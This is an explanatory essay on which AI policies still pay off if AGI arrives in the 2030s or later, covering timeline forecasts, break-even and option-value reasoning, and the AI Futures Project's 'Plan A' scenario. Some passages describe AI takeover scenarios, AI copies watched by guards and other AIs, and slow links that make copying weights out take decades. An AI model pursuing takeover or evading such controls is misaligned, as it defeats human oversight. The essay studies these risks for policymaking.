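# Which AI policies proposed for AGI in the late 2020s still make sense if it arrives in the 2030s or later

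## Late-2020s AGI forecasts and the policies built on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and a few people argue that it already has. Between 2024 and 2026, many people proposing AI laws and government programmes based their proposals on the forecast that AGI would arrive before 2030. This forecast is called short timelines, while long timelines put AGI in the 2030s or later.

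The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls an observation by the policy researcher Helen Toner that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected AGI in ten to twenty years, while people with long timelines didn't expect it for at least thirty years, if it came this century at all. By 2026, many people in the "long" camp were predicting AGI in ten or twenty years.

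### Two scenarios

Many of the proposals draw on two long pieces of writing. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the first after OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the piece, so he had a financial stake in the forecast as well as a reputational one.

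Aschenbrenner (2024), in *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, extended trend lines to argue that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". The computing power that goes into the best models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were contributing another factor of about three, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. He also counted the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks. Together, he thought, these gains would produce a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. After that, hundreds of millions of copies of the AGI could do AI research and squeeze a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He expected superintelligence by the end of the decade and some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

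The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells the story of a fictional company named OpenBrain and gives dates for the events. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable, summarised the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The US government turns the companies into something like defence contractors, China steals the leading model, and both countries cut corners on safety. The story can end with AI moving against humans as early as 2030, or with a few dozen executives and officials holding most of the power.

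*AI 2027* is more hedged than its title suggests. Alexander called it roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", since Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before publication and other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s. The scenario's text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a warning that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. The AI Futures Project starts its war games in April 2027 of the scenario, before most of what a policymaker would care about. According to its *About Us* page, it does so because that is the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

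Both pieces have now been partly tested. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reviewed Aschenbrenner's claims in May 2026 and found most of the technical and infrastructure predictions on track. His political prescriptions had not been followed. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions, and export controls had loosened instead of tightening. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on *AI 2027*'s measurable predictions for 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%.

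### The policies

From dates like these, people have argued for a range of measures:

- Transparency laws make frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, disclose their safety plans and serious incidents.
- Whistleblower protection shields employees who report dangers from inside those companies.
- Government testing gives a public body the staff and access to examine models for itself.
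- Chip export controls keep advanced AI chips out of China, to limit the computing power available there.
- A pause stops the development of more capable AI for a time; "pacing", the milder version, controls when AI above a given level is developed.
- Nationalisation moves the work into a government project or under government control.
- Capability triggers are rules that take effect once AI systems can do a stated thing, whatever the date.

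People were still making these arguments at the end of 2026. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within six to twelve months and wanted a pause until safety work had caught up. By early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a five-part outline for AI legislation in his second essay on pacing, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197*.

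A measure that makes sense for three years may make much less sense for fifteen. If the later forecasts are right, some measures would build up skills and institutions over the extra time, while others would run up costs or give rivals time to work around them.

### How far apart the forecasts are

AGI forecasts moved later during 2025, then much of the way back in 2026. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asks when the first such system will be announced. The median answer was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 by the end of October 2025 (as displayed beside a companion question by Anthony, 2020), and November 2030 a year later. The middle half of that last distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036, so forecasters still left a one-in-four chance that AGI would come after October 2036.

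Some of the people building the technology also shortened their forecasts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he was saying two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has also admitted that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention, so it should be discounted a little. Inc. Russia reported that his co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November.

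A report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, shook people most that autumn. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. The *AI 2027* team's forecast dates had moved later during 2025, but were moving earlier again by *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead). After METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them earlier still, forecasting an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027. Within days, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article in the defence press, reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI might come as soon as the following year.

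The most systematic survey available puts AGI much later than the late 2020s. It comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May, gives a median year for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

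Both years come with a condition that is easy to miss. The panel first gave the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100 at all, with a median of 80%, and then a year on the assumption that it does. To get the plain chance of AGI by 2050, you have to multiply the two:

P(by 2050) = P(by 2050, if before 2100) × P(before 2100) ≈ 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

Experts gave a conditional 25% probability of AGI by 2039, which the same calculation converts to an unconditional probability of about 20%. This estimate is a little rough because it multiplies one panel median by another, but it is adequate here. It implies that the typical expert on this panel saw about an 80% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2039, and that the unconditional probability reaches 50% somewhat after 2050.

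Ord argues that nobody should pick a camp in this disagreement. His own median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years, and he thinks the interval represents his view more honestly. He points out that even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, had a similarly wide distribution in 2026. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, with a median of 2030 and a 10% chance of a wait beyond 25 years. People who hear "2030" take it to mean within a year or so of that date, but very few of the forecasters mean that.

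### What counts as arrival

AGI forecasts vary partly because forecasters use the term for different things. Metaculus, for example, has two questions with different criteria. The question on "weakly general" AI requires, according to The Decoder, a single system that can handle tasks such as the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and exploring every room of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger question, whose terms Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, includes a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the machine. In late October 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the weaker question and November 2030 for the stronger one, a gap of about three years explained by the difference in wording.

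Elsewhere the wording varies more.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Central date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (January 2025) | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026–2027 | Forethought |
| Demis Hassabis (October 2026) | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 | Tom's Guide |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | Forethought |
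| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as readily as a person does | 2032 | Forethought |
| Toby Ord (2026) | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific progress | 2038 | Forethought |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Forethought |
| Expert panel (spring 2026) | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

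The panel's full definition is stricter than the table shows. The system must be on commercial sale, cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run, and outperform those professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in *every* such occupation, so falling short in one occupation would be enough to delay the date. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a different test, proposed by Hassabis, which is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity.

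Some forecasters don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his October 2026 *State of AI Report* with only the words "AGI 2027". This led Lee (2026) to ask, in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, how anyone could judge a year later whether the prediction was right.

The forecasters disagree about what will happen as well as about definitions. If definitions explained all the differences between forecasts, the dates in the table would get later as the bar got higher, and they don't. Kokotajlo's definition requires the skill of *top* experts, which is at least as high as the panel's 90th percentile, yet his median is twenty years earlier. The panel's conditions on price and sale might explain a few of those years, but hardly all twenty. Comparing answers to the same question is a better check. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra all estimated when AI could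 replace 99% of the remote jobs that existed then, and their medians were still far apart.

Some recent evidence on forecasters' accuracy does not favour those who expect AGI late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results had exceeded most panelists' near-term expectations. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a panel member who also faults his own forecasts, puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025. The gap is most striking in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize class. In November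 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that passed a first round of independent technical checks, though the Clay Mathematics Institute has yet to recognise it.

I would be a mistake to read the 2050 median as refuted, though.

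## How to test a policy when the arrival date is uncertain

Lawmakers can't wait for forecasters to agree on when AGI will arrive. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that the uncertainty will probably last until AGI is imminent, when only blunt, hurried responses will be possible. Lawmakers therefore have to judge each policy across a range of arrival dates by asking how its benefits and drawbacks change as the wait gets longer.

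### Costs and benefits over time

A policy can have one-time costs, such as setting up an agency, and costs that recur every year until AGI arrives, such as the wages of compliance staff or the revenue companies lose when tests delay their products. It can also do harm that repeal can't undo. If officials warn of an imminent disaster that doesn't come, they can withdraw the warning, but people will still trust them less the next time.

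Benefits also change with time. An agreement among the few companies that lead AI in 2026 loses value if other companies have overtaken them by 2036, but expertise tends to gain value. Ord recalls that when he met the researcher Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of "AI governance", which now has hundreds of practitioners.

A simple formula puts the pieces together:

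V(T) = B(T) − K − c(T − t0)

T is the year AGI arrives, and t0 is the year the policy starts. V(T) is the policy's net value if AGI arrives in year T, B(T) is its benefit, K is the one-off set-up cost, and c is the annual cost. The *break-even date* is the arrival date after which the accumulated cost exceeds the benefit. If the benefit is the same for every arrival date, the policy breaks even (B − K)/c years after it starts.

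Two invented policies, measured in arbitrary units, show how much the break-even time can vary. A policy with B = 10, K = 1 and c = 0.1 breaks even after (10 − 1)/0.1 = 90 years. A policy with B = 50, K = 0 and c = 5 breaks even after 50/5 = 10 years.

| Years until AGI arrives | Net value of the cheap policy | Net value of the costly policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7 | 35 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | 7 | −50 |
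| 50 | 4 | −200 |
| 90 | 0 | −400 |

The costly policy is worth four times as much as the cheap one if AGI comes in three years, but after twenty years it has cost twice its maximum benefit. The break-even dates shift a lot if the benefits change over time. If the costly policy's benefit shrinks by 10% a year, its cost matches its benefit in under six years instead of ten. If the cheap policy's benefit grows by more than 0.1 a year, it has no break-even date, because the benefit grows faster than the cost.

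### What the break-even date leaves out

To decide whether to adopt a policy, a government also needs a probability for each arrival date. Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Suppose that the costly policy starts in January 2027, that AGI arrives halfway through whichever term it falls in (or halfway through what remains of the current one), and that "later" means a wait of twenty years. The average wait is then:

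0.28 × 1 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.13 × 8 + 0.24 × 20 ≈ 7.5 years

Over that wait, the policy costs about 38 and returns 50, so its expected value is about 12. Using only Kokotajlo's median of 2030 would have given about 35. The expected value depends on the average wait, and a modest chance of a very long wait makes the average much longer than the median. If "later" means thirty years instead of twenty, the expected value falls close to zero.

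The Forecasting Research Institute's expert figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The costly policy clearly fails on this forecast. Even with the earliest arrival dates those figures allow, the average wait is about 16 years and the policy's expected value is about −31. The cheap policy passes on both forecasts, and its benefits would still slightly exceed its costs if AGI arrived in 2100.

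Averaging like this follows the standard rule for public decisions, which is to accept a risk if its expected net present value is positive. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), notes that economists justify the rule when people know the probabilities and can spread the risk through insurance. It considers both conditions doubtful for climate change, and they look at least as doubtful for AGI. So the averages are best used to find out which beliefs a policy depends on.

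The test should also consider whether a policy can be reversed. Suppose a sunset clause ends the costly policy after ten years. On Kokotajlo's probabilities, with "later" meaning thirty years, the clause raises the expected value from about 0.4 to about 12, even though the policy brings no benefit if AGI arrives after the repeal. A government reviewing the policy in 2037 should also ignore what it has already spent. If it then expects AGI within five years, another 25 units of cost would bring 50 units of benefit, so it should keep the policy even though the break-even date has passed.

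The case for reversible policy is older than the AGI debate. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described a dilemma in which governments intervene either too early, when they know too little, or too late, when change has become hard. *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* summarises his answer as governing in steps, with measures that can be reversed.

A government may also be able to adopt the policy later. Pindyck (2001) pointed out in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* that the alternatives to adopting a policy today include adopting it next year or the year after, as well as never adopting it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis overlooks that unrecoverable spending is a reason to wait for more information and that irreparable damage is a reason to act now.

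Pindyck's worked example is a pollution policy that costs $2 billion, none of which can be recovered. The expected benefit is $2.5 billion, so by the ordinary analysis the government should adopt it at once. But the harm from each ton of pollution might turn out to be 50% higher or 50% lower than it seems today, with equal probability, and in ten years everyone will know which. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion, because the government may never need to spend the money, and costs $1.243 billion in extra pollution damage. That makes waiting better by $87 million. When Pindyck halves the rate at which the pollution clears naturally, which makes the damage harder to reverse, adopting at once is better by $162 million.

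The case for waiting is weaker for AGI than in this example, because the ten years might not settle anything and AGI could arrive during them, after which the policy may be useless. On Kokotajlo's probabilities, delaying the costly policy from January 2027 to January 2029 saves an expected 8.6 units of cost but gives up 28% of the benefit, or 14 units. For someone who puts the chance of AGI in those two years at 5%, the same delay saves almost 10 units of cost and gives up only 2.5 units of benefit. People who agree on a policy's costs and effects can therefore still disagree about when to adopt it if their forecasts differ.

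Some policies also take time to work. *AI pause*, an essay in favour of pausing as soon as possible, objects to plans for stopping at the last safe moment because stopping will itself take a while. A capability trigger can put off the yearly cost without guessing a date, although it can go off too early or too late. So can paying for preparations that make later action possible, which is the idea behind "radical optionality".

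### Which timelines to plan for

People who work on AI risk have argued for years about how much weight to give the possibility that AGI arrives early. In 2022 the policy researcher Miles Brundage thought that the right actions mostly didn't depend on the arrival date. He has since disowned that view because he concluded that most policymakers act only when a situation seems urgent. In his later essay *Time's Up for AI Policy*, he called for immediate action because he considered AI that beats people in nearly every cognitive domain "almost certain" within a few years.

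Siméon Campos, posting as simeon_c, recommended different governance strategies depending on whether AGI arrives before or after 2030 (*AGI Timelines in Governance*, Effective Altruism Forum, 2022). If it arrives before 2030, he expected an organisation already trying to build AGI to succeed first (85%), and he didn't expect national policy to have strong positive effects (70%), because legislation takes years. He therefore favoured working directly with the leading companies and accepting riskier projects. If it arrives later, he expected more companies and probably some governments to be in the race, more chip suppliers, and China to be more likely to lead. In that case he recommended recruiting young researchers, building a safety community in China and working with national governments.

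He used "strong" to mean rules such as forcing companies to isolate their best models from the internet during training. The American transparency laws of 2025 and 2026 are much weaker, so they don't disprove his claim.

A reader commented under the post that nobody should plan around a single timeline when the uncertainty is so large. The reader argued that gambles that look good if AGI comes soon usually lose more if it comes later than they gain if it comes soon. Campos partly agreed, replying that large funders should hedge, for example by paying for safety work in China even if they expect AGI soon. He still thought that preparing for every date would take too many resources for a single person or small organisation, and that they should pick one to aim at.

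*What timelines to act on*, by Oscar Delaney, gives the fullest list of reasons to plan for an early arrival. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's work matters more. The near future is also easier to predict, which makes plans more reliable. And people who prepare for an early date can change course if it passes, but people who prepare for a late one can't recover the lost time if AGI comes early. In favor of planning for a later date, Delaney notes that young researchers will have more influence by then and that some things, such as international agreements, need many steps in sequence. He finds the early case slightly stronger and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's own forecast.

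This rule gives very different dates depending on whose forecast is used. Kokotajlo's 30th percentile falls in about 2029, while the typical expert's falls in the mid-2040s, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, disputes the assumption that effort counts most if AGI comes soon. "Leverage" here means how much good an effort does *if* a given timeline turns out to be right, leaving aside how likely that timeline is. Taylor and MacAskill compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept that fewer people will have worked on the problem by 2027 and that the risk of AI taking over is higher. But a longer wait also lets money, staff and knowledge grow, and preventing a takeover is worth more if the world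 that survives it is a better one. For takeover risk, the calculation is:

impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Taylor and MacAskill each estimate the value of the future by multiplying the chances of avoiding failures other than AI takeover, such as a tiny group seizing power or a catastrophic war. Taylor gets 0.21 for arrival in 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, while MacAskill gets 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Early arrival loses value mainly because a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and late arrival mainly because authoritarian governments are more likely to lead. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it in the 2027 world by about 1.3 points on Taylor's numbers, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

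Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today should probably focus on early arrival. Funders should probably aim closer to 2035, because it's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Work on making the future better, as opposed to preventing a takeover, probably matters most if AGI is more than ten years away.

The individual probabilities are guesses, and Taylor and MacAskill admit that they might have reached a different ranking on another day. Their argument about resources is stronger. It also counters the common claim that people can do long-timeline work later if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Some of that work can't be postponed without loss, since a research community that takes fifteen years to mature has to start fifteen years before it is needed.

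Ord makes a similar point about slow projects such as books, which he thinks take about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of a book's expected value. He thinks governments should hedge more against early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it instead of just hedging against it.

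### No-regret measures

Some people would rather not choose between planning for early and late AGI. *Enough about AI timelines* suggests that if new forecasts keep changing what someone does, their project may not have been robust enough. A *no-regret measure* is a policy worth adopting whether AGI arrives early or late.

The term is also common in climate policy, where its meaning is stricter. The IPCC uses "no-regret options" for ways of cutting emissions whose benefits exceed their costs even *without* counting the climate damage they prevent. Cleaner local air might be enough to justify one, for example. The equivalent AI policy would pay for itself even if AGI never came. If b is the yearly benefit that a policy brings before AGI arrives, the formula becomes:

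V(T) = B(T) − K − (c − b)(T − t0)

When b is at least as large as c, a longer wait does not add to the net cost. The IPCC also warns that studies using the label have usually left out some of the external costs and the costs of putting a policy into practice, so AI proposals should be checked for the same omissions.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the idea to his own policy work. Forum users have shared an excerpt in which he worries about betting on policies that make sense only under short timelines, and one critic took it as proof that Anthropic resisted regulation to protect technological progress. The excerpt is genuine and comes from the 24 March 2025 issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025). In the full text, Clark is more torn than the critic suggested.

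Clark lists four measures he had supported and thought useful whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040: outside organisations that test AI models, better government monitoring of the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and stronger security at frontier developers. He says these would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI came in late 2026 or 2027.

He also considers stronger measures, which he expects to regret if AGI is far off. Extreme security would make life miserable for laboratory staff and slow their work, and the companies might eventually abandon it. Compulsory third-party testing before release would add friction and could provoke a backlash like the one in 2024 against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Dramatic public demonstrations of misuse might persuade politicians, but they might also give someone the idea of trying it, and if the harm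 didn't follow, people would be less inclined to listen to the next warning.

Security and testing appear among both the safe measures and the regrettable ones, so the difference lies in how far each measure goes and whether it is compulsory. Clark doesn't put numbers on any of this. Chip factories and power stations are so expensive that building them is "no regret" only if there is other demand for them.

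Anthropic has since changed its position on mandatory testing. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company used to back measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws, partly because nobody knew what form the risks would take. In 2026 he called for mandatory third-party tests of the largest models and for government power to block their release. OpenAI moved the same way that September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities.

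Amodei still expects powerful AI within a year or two, but part of his case for testing models no longer depends on that forecast. He points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities already threatened banks and infrastructure. Tests that catch such dangers are useful every year, whenever AGI arrives. His proposal also covers biological weapons and loss of control, risks he says may soon follow, so the case for those tests still depends more on a forecast.

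## How the AI 2027 authors changed their forecasts and proposals

The AI Futures Project has published forecasts and policy proposals for long enough that readers can check whether its proposals change when its forecasts do. Both have changed, but at different times.

### The forecasts

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had already shortened their AGI timelines by decades before they published *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's answers on Metaculus in 2018 implied a median of about 2070, but by the end of 2022 his median was 2027. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 by April 2025. AI Futures Project collected these figures in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, posted in January 2026. AGI here has Kokotajlo's stricter meaning, which takes top experts as the standard.

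For nine months after the scenario came out, both medians kept moving later.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland changed his forecast in July because the team had corrected its forecasting model and because of evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down ("downlift"). Kokotajlo changed his in August after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. By November he was giving his forecast as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", because progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario.

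Lifland's move to 2035 that month came from early results of a new model, which the team released on 31 December. The AI Futures Model starts from METR's *time horizons*, the length of coding task that AI can complete, and estimates when AI will reach the *Automated Coder* milestone, when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It then estimates how long the remaining steps to AGI and superintelligence will take. Lifland put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did, and AGI about a year and a half earlier, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

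Several newspapers reported the new model as a large retreat, and AI Futures Project corrected them in the January post. It said the articles wrongly implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Some articles had compared the old *most likely* year with a new *median*, which exaggerates the change because a forecast with a long tail of later dates has a median later than its most likely year. Some had also attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the default settings were Lifland's. Measured from median to median, with a year given alone treated as the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by about two and a half years since April 2025 and Lifland's by three and a half.

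In April 2026 both men moved back towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder became mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030. METR's time horizons had been growing faster, and the team now put their doubling time at four to four and a half months, compared with about seven months over the longer run. Lifland's new date was close to his April 2025 forecast of 2030 for a "superhuman coder", a similar but slightly more demanding milestone.

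AI Futures Project published another update on 16 August, with "more methods for forecasting coding automation". The dates moved only slightly earlier, but they no longer depended so heavily on time horizons. One new method uses *coding uplift*, the number of times faster that software engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time and thought 20 would correspond to the Automated Coder. He expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, which gives:

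months to wait = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That points to about May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows well. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought its method biased the result downwards. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. With 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as a lower bound, the same formula gives 45 months, or spring 2030.

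Starting with the August update, the forecasts also assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. Until then, the authors had never been consistent about whether they were allowing for governments slowing AI down.

### From prediction to advice

The authors presented *AI 2027* as a prediction, not a recommendation. Lifland said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wrote it because nobody had produced a good scenario that played events all the way through. It has two endings, a race and a slowdown. The slowdown ending goes better, but the authors didn't offer it as a plan. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares that ending to a desperate last throw that happens to work.

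Later in 2025 the project's blog carried a guest post with actual proposals. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, wrote for himself, though a note at the top explained that most of the project's staff tentatively agreed with him. He sorted possible futures into four plans that the team was already using internally:

- Plan A is an international agreement, chiefly between the US and China, that stretches takeoff over about ten years. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability.
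- Under Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year over China and then spends it on making AI safe, sabotaging rival projects that won't cooperate.
- Plan C leaves the race to companies, with a leader that worries about safety and hopes to slow down later.
- Plan D is the same race with a leader that doesn't worry.

Marsh thought Plan A was by far the safest plan and also the least likely. His proposals were meant to improve its chances over the next two or three years. First, he thought the government had to understand what was happening. He wanted Congress to set up a joint select committee on AGI, perhaps for two years, with the power to subpoena company leaders, and he wanted the White House and the Commerce Department to bring in technical staff through secondments and a reserve corps. Second, he thought the US had to be ready to make a deal. He wanted it to start a registry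 of AI chips, recording each chip's location and owner, and to develop equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Without it, inspectors could stop training only by unplugging the chips, which the companies would fight because it would cut off their income.

Most of these proposals are cheap and would lose little if AGI took much longer to arrive. The exception is the committee, which might have to be created again in the 2030s if it sat from 2026 to 2028. Marsh argued that delay makes the registry harder to build, because there will be more chips to find and China will make more of its own.

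Marsh was unsure about five other ideas: data centres secure enough to resist foreign states, preparations to sabotage rivals' data centres, export controls on chips, export controls on chipmaking equipment, and a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Most of them strengthen the US in case there is no agreement. That might push China to negotiate, or it might make the US less interested in negotiating. Tight security would also make it harder for outsiders to see a dangerous project under way, in Marsh's view. He feared that a Manhattan Project would concentrate power or be badly run.

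### Plan A

The fuller "positive vision" promised in the note above Marsh's post took longer than the planned couple of months. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and three co-authors published it on 9 July 2026 in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which introduces it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would.

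The plan has four principles. Governments would gain time by preventing a runaway process in which AI improves AI, companies would do their research in the open, many companies and countries would share the power that AI brings, and the whole arrangement would stay reversible. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", which are the numbers that make up a trained model.

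The deal comes in 2029, after a presidential election dominated by AI. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models while negotiators work out permanent rules. The US and China then take joint control of the supply of AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Inspectors use customer records to trace the chips already sold, and giant data centres are hard to hide. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of these chips. All of them go to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can enter. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop.

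Training resumes in the early 2030s under what the authors call "total research transparency". Frontier developers publish their algorithms and let outsiders use their models. They keep the weights secret because a hidden project could use them to start an intelligence explosion, and anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Existing companies keep training and selling models, but under a capability limit that both countries raise together. The plan also slows the search for better algorithms, so most of the progress comes from extra chips, which inspectors can count.

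In the mid-2030s the two countries stop advancing AI once it is about as capable as the greatest human experts. Billions of copies then work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Nobody has to trust these copies fully, because guards and other AIs watch them, and the data centres' connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. Alexander puts this stage at about ten years, although the scenario's dates allow closer to five. Meanwhile the economy grows at triple-digit rates, and governments share the proceeds through a "citizen's dividend".

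In the story, people become confident around 2040 that the AIs are aligned and give them control of what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. An AI would refuse to launch nuclear weapons for someone attempting a coup, for example, but elected leaders would still decide ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, mostly for narrative reasons. Alexander thinks that if the aligned AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should give them that time.

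So the pause has no fixed end. It lasts until alignment succeeds, and any doubt about that prolongs it. The team asked Alexander to stress that its timetable is provisional, and that it would recommend going slower or faster if the balance of risks changed.

The pause could also end because the deal collapses. To discourage this, the authors propose "mutually assured compute destruction", in which China would build its new data centres in Canada and the US would build its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the rival's army. If the deal broke down, each side would expect either to lose its computers to the rival's soldiers or to destroy them itself first, so neither would gain by leaving.

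The AI 2027 authors are sympathetic to a complete halt, which they call Plan S, for "shut it all down". Their main worry is that it wouldn't last. Alexander points to the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lapsed after a few decades, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. A hidden Chinese project using the missing 1.5% of chips might reach superintelligence after more than a decade. Better algorithms and chips would also let smaller and smaller computers train dangerous models, until inspectors could no longer find them all. In a comment on the announcement on the forum LessWrong, a member of the AI Futures Project team conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

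### Objections

A commenter on the same LessWrong thread argued that counting chips is not enough, because researchers who remain free to publish will probably discover an algorithm so efficient that it needs only modest hardware. The commenter wanted penalties for spreading such ideas, which is close to the opposite of transparency. The team replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader supported the plan, estimating that 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If that estimate is much too high, inspectors who count chips would miss much of the progress.

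The researcher Tom Davidson raised a related worry, "dry tinder": if the two countries build huge data centres during the slowdown, they could race faster if the deal collapsed. Larsen largely accepts the logic. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that he thinks building the data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious threat, verification is reliable, and the threat to destroy the computers is reliable. Needing all three conditions makes the plan fragile, but the authors still prefer it to the present arrangement, in which frontier developers already work largely in secret.

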